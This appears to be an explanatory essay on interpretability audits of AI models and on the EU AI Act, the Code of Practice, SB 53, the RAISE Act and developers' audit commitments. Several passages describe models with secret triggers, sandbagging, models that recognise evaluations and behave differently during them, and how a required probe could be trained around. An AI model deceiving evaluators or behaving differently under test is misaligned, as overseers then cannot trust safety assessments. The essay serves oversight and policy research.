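The more ambitious hope is that researchers will eventually understand nearly everything in a model. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2024 that interpretability might one day give "strong assurances" about how models behave, and Olah had earlier imagined going through a complete set of features. Automated research makes this more plausible now. AI agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, and they could examine far more units than people can. They might also find better ways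 to divide a model into parts.

Automation is most promising for dealing with the sheer number of components to check. It helps less with untried inputs, unless the agents can also prove claims about whole classes of input, for example that nothing in a pupil's message can reach the units that switch off the safeguards. Someone would also have to check the agents' work, since an agent that missed a fault would report the same clean result as one that examined a model with no faults.

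The available evidence supports Nanda's position for current audits. A fair test of the more ambitious position would give automated auditors some models with a secret trigger and some without. The auditors would not have an earlier version of any model or any prompt that contained the trigger. They would have to find the triggers and also identify the models that had none, which AuditBench did not test.

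## What do laws, standards and developers rely on these methods to show?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to show what happens inside a model. The EU's rules come closest, because they offer some evaluators access to activations and let the European Commission demand a model's weights. Developers use interpretability more than any law requires, but they have made few firm commitments about what it will show.

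The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI, such as credit scoring. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs evaluations that the Commission carries out itself. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models.

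| Text | Applies from | Evidence from a model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 (explaining a decision) | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules it relies on apply later | Does not ask for it |
| AI Act, Article 13 (transparency of high-risk systems) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Allows it |
| AI Act, Article 55 (evaluating the most advanced models) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Allows it |
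| Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025 | Gives evaluators access to activations "as appropriate" |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | 10 August 2026 | Lets the Commission demand access |
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Does not ask for it |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Does not ask for it |

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late.

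Under these texts, a bank may have to explain a refused loan to the customer, and a developer may have to test a model for severe risks or argue that it is safe enough to release. These three tasks require different depths of audit.

### Explaining one decision

*Article 86* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Legislators did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

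This kind of explanation usually needs only the shallowest audit, known-target detection. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the customer suspects their postcode was the reason. The bank can run the application 100 times with the real postcode and 100 times with a different one. If the model refuses it 95 times with the real postcode and 40 times with the other, the bank can tell that the postcode made a large difference without inspecting the model's activations.

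The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of data protection law in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a company cannot explain an automated decision simply by handing over a complex formula, but suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would be closer to the formula than to that kind of explanation.

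Internal evidence would be more useful if the bank didn't know which factor to change. A probe might show that the model had inferred the customer's ethnicity from other details, and a steering test might show whether the inference affected the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. But a fluent, false explanation, which both language models and natural language autoencoders can produce, would lead a customer to challenge the wrong thing.

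The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that rents a closed model usually cannot read its activations, so it depends on what the provider supplies. Article 13, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* page, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the ways to meet this requirement. But Article 13 requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and a provider could meet that standard with good instructions and test results.

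Some banks are already trying to examine the internal workings of the models they use. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Tatsat and Shater's 2025 paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, applied such techniques to financial tasks, including sentiment analysis and bias detection. This work shows that a regulated industry is interested in the tools, but not that any financial regulator accepts their output as evidence, or that they explain individual decisions better than changing the inputs and observing the result does.

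### Evaluating a model for severe risks

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to include adversarial testing. The Act does not name any method.

The Code of Practice names four risks that every developer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and "model organisms" (models with planted behaviours), but not interpretability. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected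 behaviours, so it calls for two depths of audit, known-target detection and open-ended discovery.

In the Code, the rules on access are the ones relevant to interpretability. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including activations and gradients "as appropriate", and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also have enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days. Outside evaluators must get adequate access too, although a developer need not use them if its model is similar to one already judged safe or if it cannot find anyone qualified.

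The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the first decision to the developer. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing the risk, so a developer could argue that activations are unnecessary because behavioural tests are enough. This argument is reasonable for many dangerous abilities. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model can find software flaws by giving it software that contains them.

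The argument is weaker when a model might behave differently during a test. The Code requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, which requires access to its activations, revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

The Code's requirements may also become stricter without any change to its wording. Signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond established best practice. If an interpretability method clearly outperformed behavioural tests at finding a severe risk, a developer who ignored it would have to explain why. Benchmarks so far have not shown such an advantage in open-ended discovery.

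The Commission has had stronger powers of its own since August 2026. Under Article 92, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page reproduces, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough. The July regulation sets out what it can demand, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is working. The Commission can request everything the developer's own employees can see, and require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

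Modifying the system state would cover steering and switching off latents. Turning off the logs also makes it harder for a developer to learn the tests and adjust the model to pass them. The regulation sets rules for choosing independent experts but does not specify which tools they should use or how reliable a tool must be before its results count.

### Arguing that a model is safe to deploy

A developer who wants to release a model has to combine the test results into an argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Under the Code, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion in detail and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

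A claim that a model contains no dangerous behaviour would need assurance of absence, the deepest kind of audit, which current tools cannot provide. The Code doesn't require such a claim, because "acceptable" risk doesn't have to be zero, but developers have to include a safety margin for the limits of their assessments. They must also consider, among other factors, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose argument relies on an interpretability tool should therefore report how often the tool has missed planted behaviours, and use a larger margin if it misses many.

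California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers may include evidence from activations in these documents, but they don't have to.

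SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This may turn out to be its most important rule for interpretability, because a company that announced its tools had proved a model free of deception would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. It would face little legal risk if it instead reported that the tools had found no deception and gave their miss rate.

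New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Neither state's law gives evaluators a right to see a model's weights or activations.

### What developers have committed to

The best-known target came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* set the company a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Those include problems nobody has thought of, so meeting the goal would require finding problems without knowing what to look for, as well as detecting known ones. Results on auditing benchmarks published in 2026 are not close to this goal.

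Anthropic made a more modest commitment in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. In February 2026 it promised to complete systematic "alignment assessments" of Claude by 1 October. According to the archive *Previous goals* (2026), interpretability was supposed to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic also planned to test its assessments on deliberately misaligned models. It was highly confident of achieving the rest of the goal but only moderately confident about the interpretability parts, partly because there might not be enough time to apply the techniques to a new model before its release.

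On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It also reported testing its arguments on misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic did not say in the update whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural tests would have missed, which was the most useful part of the original goal for judging these tools.

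Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) no longer has a dated goal for interpretability. The company says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. It calls the roadmap "subject to change" but says it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them. An outside review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had already criticised this flexibility, arguing that a plan the company can change at any time depends mainly on trust. The retired goal supports that criticism, although Anthropic kept the original wording online, so outsiders can compare the promise with the result.

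Developers have recently given outside evaluators much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports.

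OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Goodfire's main business is interpretability, which gives it relevant expertise but also a commercial reason to present its methods favourably. Its reports will be more convincing if they compare those methods with simpler ones.

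These arrangements are voluntary, and the developer chooses the evaluators. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this kind of access, including who should pay for the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

### Should the law require white-box audits?

Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access in 2024, saying it allows stronger attacks on a model's safeguards, better interpretation of its behaviour and further training to bring out hidden abilities. They also thought technical, physical and legal measures could keep the security risks small. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) extends the argument to the EU. It lists types of evaluation that need more than black-box access, including interpretability, gradient analysis and retraining, and discusses how to protect a developer's secrets. It describes evaluations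 on the developer's premises as the best option but not yet feasible. The agreements with METR and others suggest that some practical obstacles are smaller than they seemed, at least for a few trusted evaluators.

The case for access to model internals has become stronger as models have become harder to assess from the outside. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This weakens the evidence from behavioural tests, and an evaluator who wants to suppress the suspicion inside the model needs access to its activations.

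Written reasoning may also become less informative. The Code's examples of changes that developers should report to the AI Office include reasoning that has become less legible to people. If written reasoning does become weaker evidence, activations are one of the few sources left.

The main argument against legally requiring interpretability scans is that immature tools can make people more confident than they should be. Suppose that one in ten models has a serious hidden behaviour, and that the required scan finds such behaviours 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, the scan would pass the 900 normal ones and 80 of the 100 that have the behaviour. A model that passes would therefore have an 80 in 980 chance of having the behaviour, or about 8%, compared with 10% before the scan. A tool that found 90% of cases would reduce the chance to about 1%, but the model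 would receive the same certificate in either case.

A mandatory scan could also make the tool less reliable. If a model had to pass a particular probe before release, a developer could keep training the model until the probe no longer flagged it. That training might remove the dangerous behaviour, or it might only change how the model represents that behaviour. The required scan could also take money away from behavioural tests that would have found more problems.

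These objections apply to a law that requires a particular method or treats a clean result as proof of safety. They are much weaker against a law that requires access to the model, because evaluators can use that access to retrain the model or attack its safeguards, neither of which depends on interpretability. Access also lets evaluators decide not to use interpretability tools they find unreliable.

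Security remains a real risk, because each additional person with access to a model's weights might leak them. That risk is a reason to limit who gets access and to let evaluators work on the developer's systems, but not a good reason to restrict evaluators to a chat window.

The EU's approach of providing access without prescribing a method therefore fits the current evidence better than ignoring internals or requiring an interpretability certificate. Its main weakness is that developers initially decide when access to activations is "appropriate". A stronger version would require them to justify a refusal in writing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could similarly require developers to publish what access their outside evaluators had.

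### What an auditor should disclose

A regulator can judge an interpretability result only if the report explains how the auditor got it. The Code already requires developers to describe how they scored their evaluations and what access evaluators had. It also requires at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For tools that read a model's internals, an audit report should also include the following:

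- The exact version of the model, and whether it is the version that the public will use. The report should state whether the auditor could compare it with an earlier version, since many of the best results with planted behaviours depended on that.
- The layers that the tool covered and the text that the developer or auditor used to train it. A tool trained only on English web pages may miss something that appears in long coding tasks.
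- What the tool leaves out. For a sparse autoencoder, this means the effect on the model's predictions as well as the share of variation explained, which can look excellent when the gaps are large.
- How often the tool catches similar behaviours and how often it raises false alarms. The auditor should give the number of test cases too. A probe that caught 45 of 50 known cases has a measured catch rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be below 80%.
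- How simpler methods did on the same question, including prompting, a linear probe and, for latents, a dictionary with random directions.
- Every lead that the auditor followed, including the ones that came to nothing. A striking latent means less if it was the only one of 200 that seemed to fit.
- Which claims the auditor confirmed by another method, such as changing the prompt, searching the training data or steering the model.
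- Who paid for the audit, who made the tool, and what the developer removed from the report or asked the auditor to delay.

The report's conclusion should also go only as deep as the evidence supports. An auditor of the pharmacy's assistant might report that a probe for brand favouritism caught 45 of 50 known cases and found none in 20,000 real conversations. The pharmacy could use that result to decide how closely to monitor the assistant. If the auditor wrote instead that the assistant had no hidden preferences, the pharmacy might not monitor it at all.
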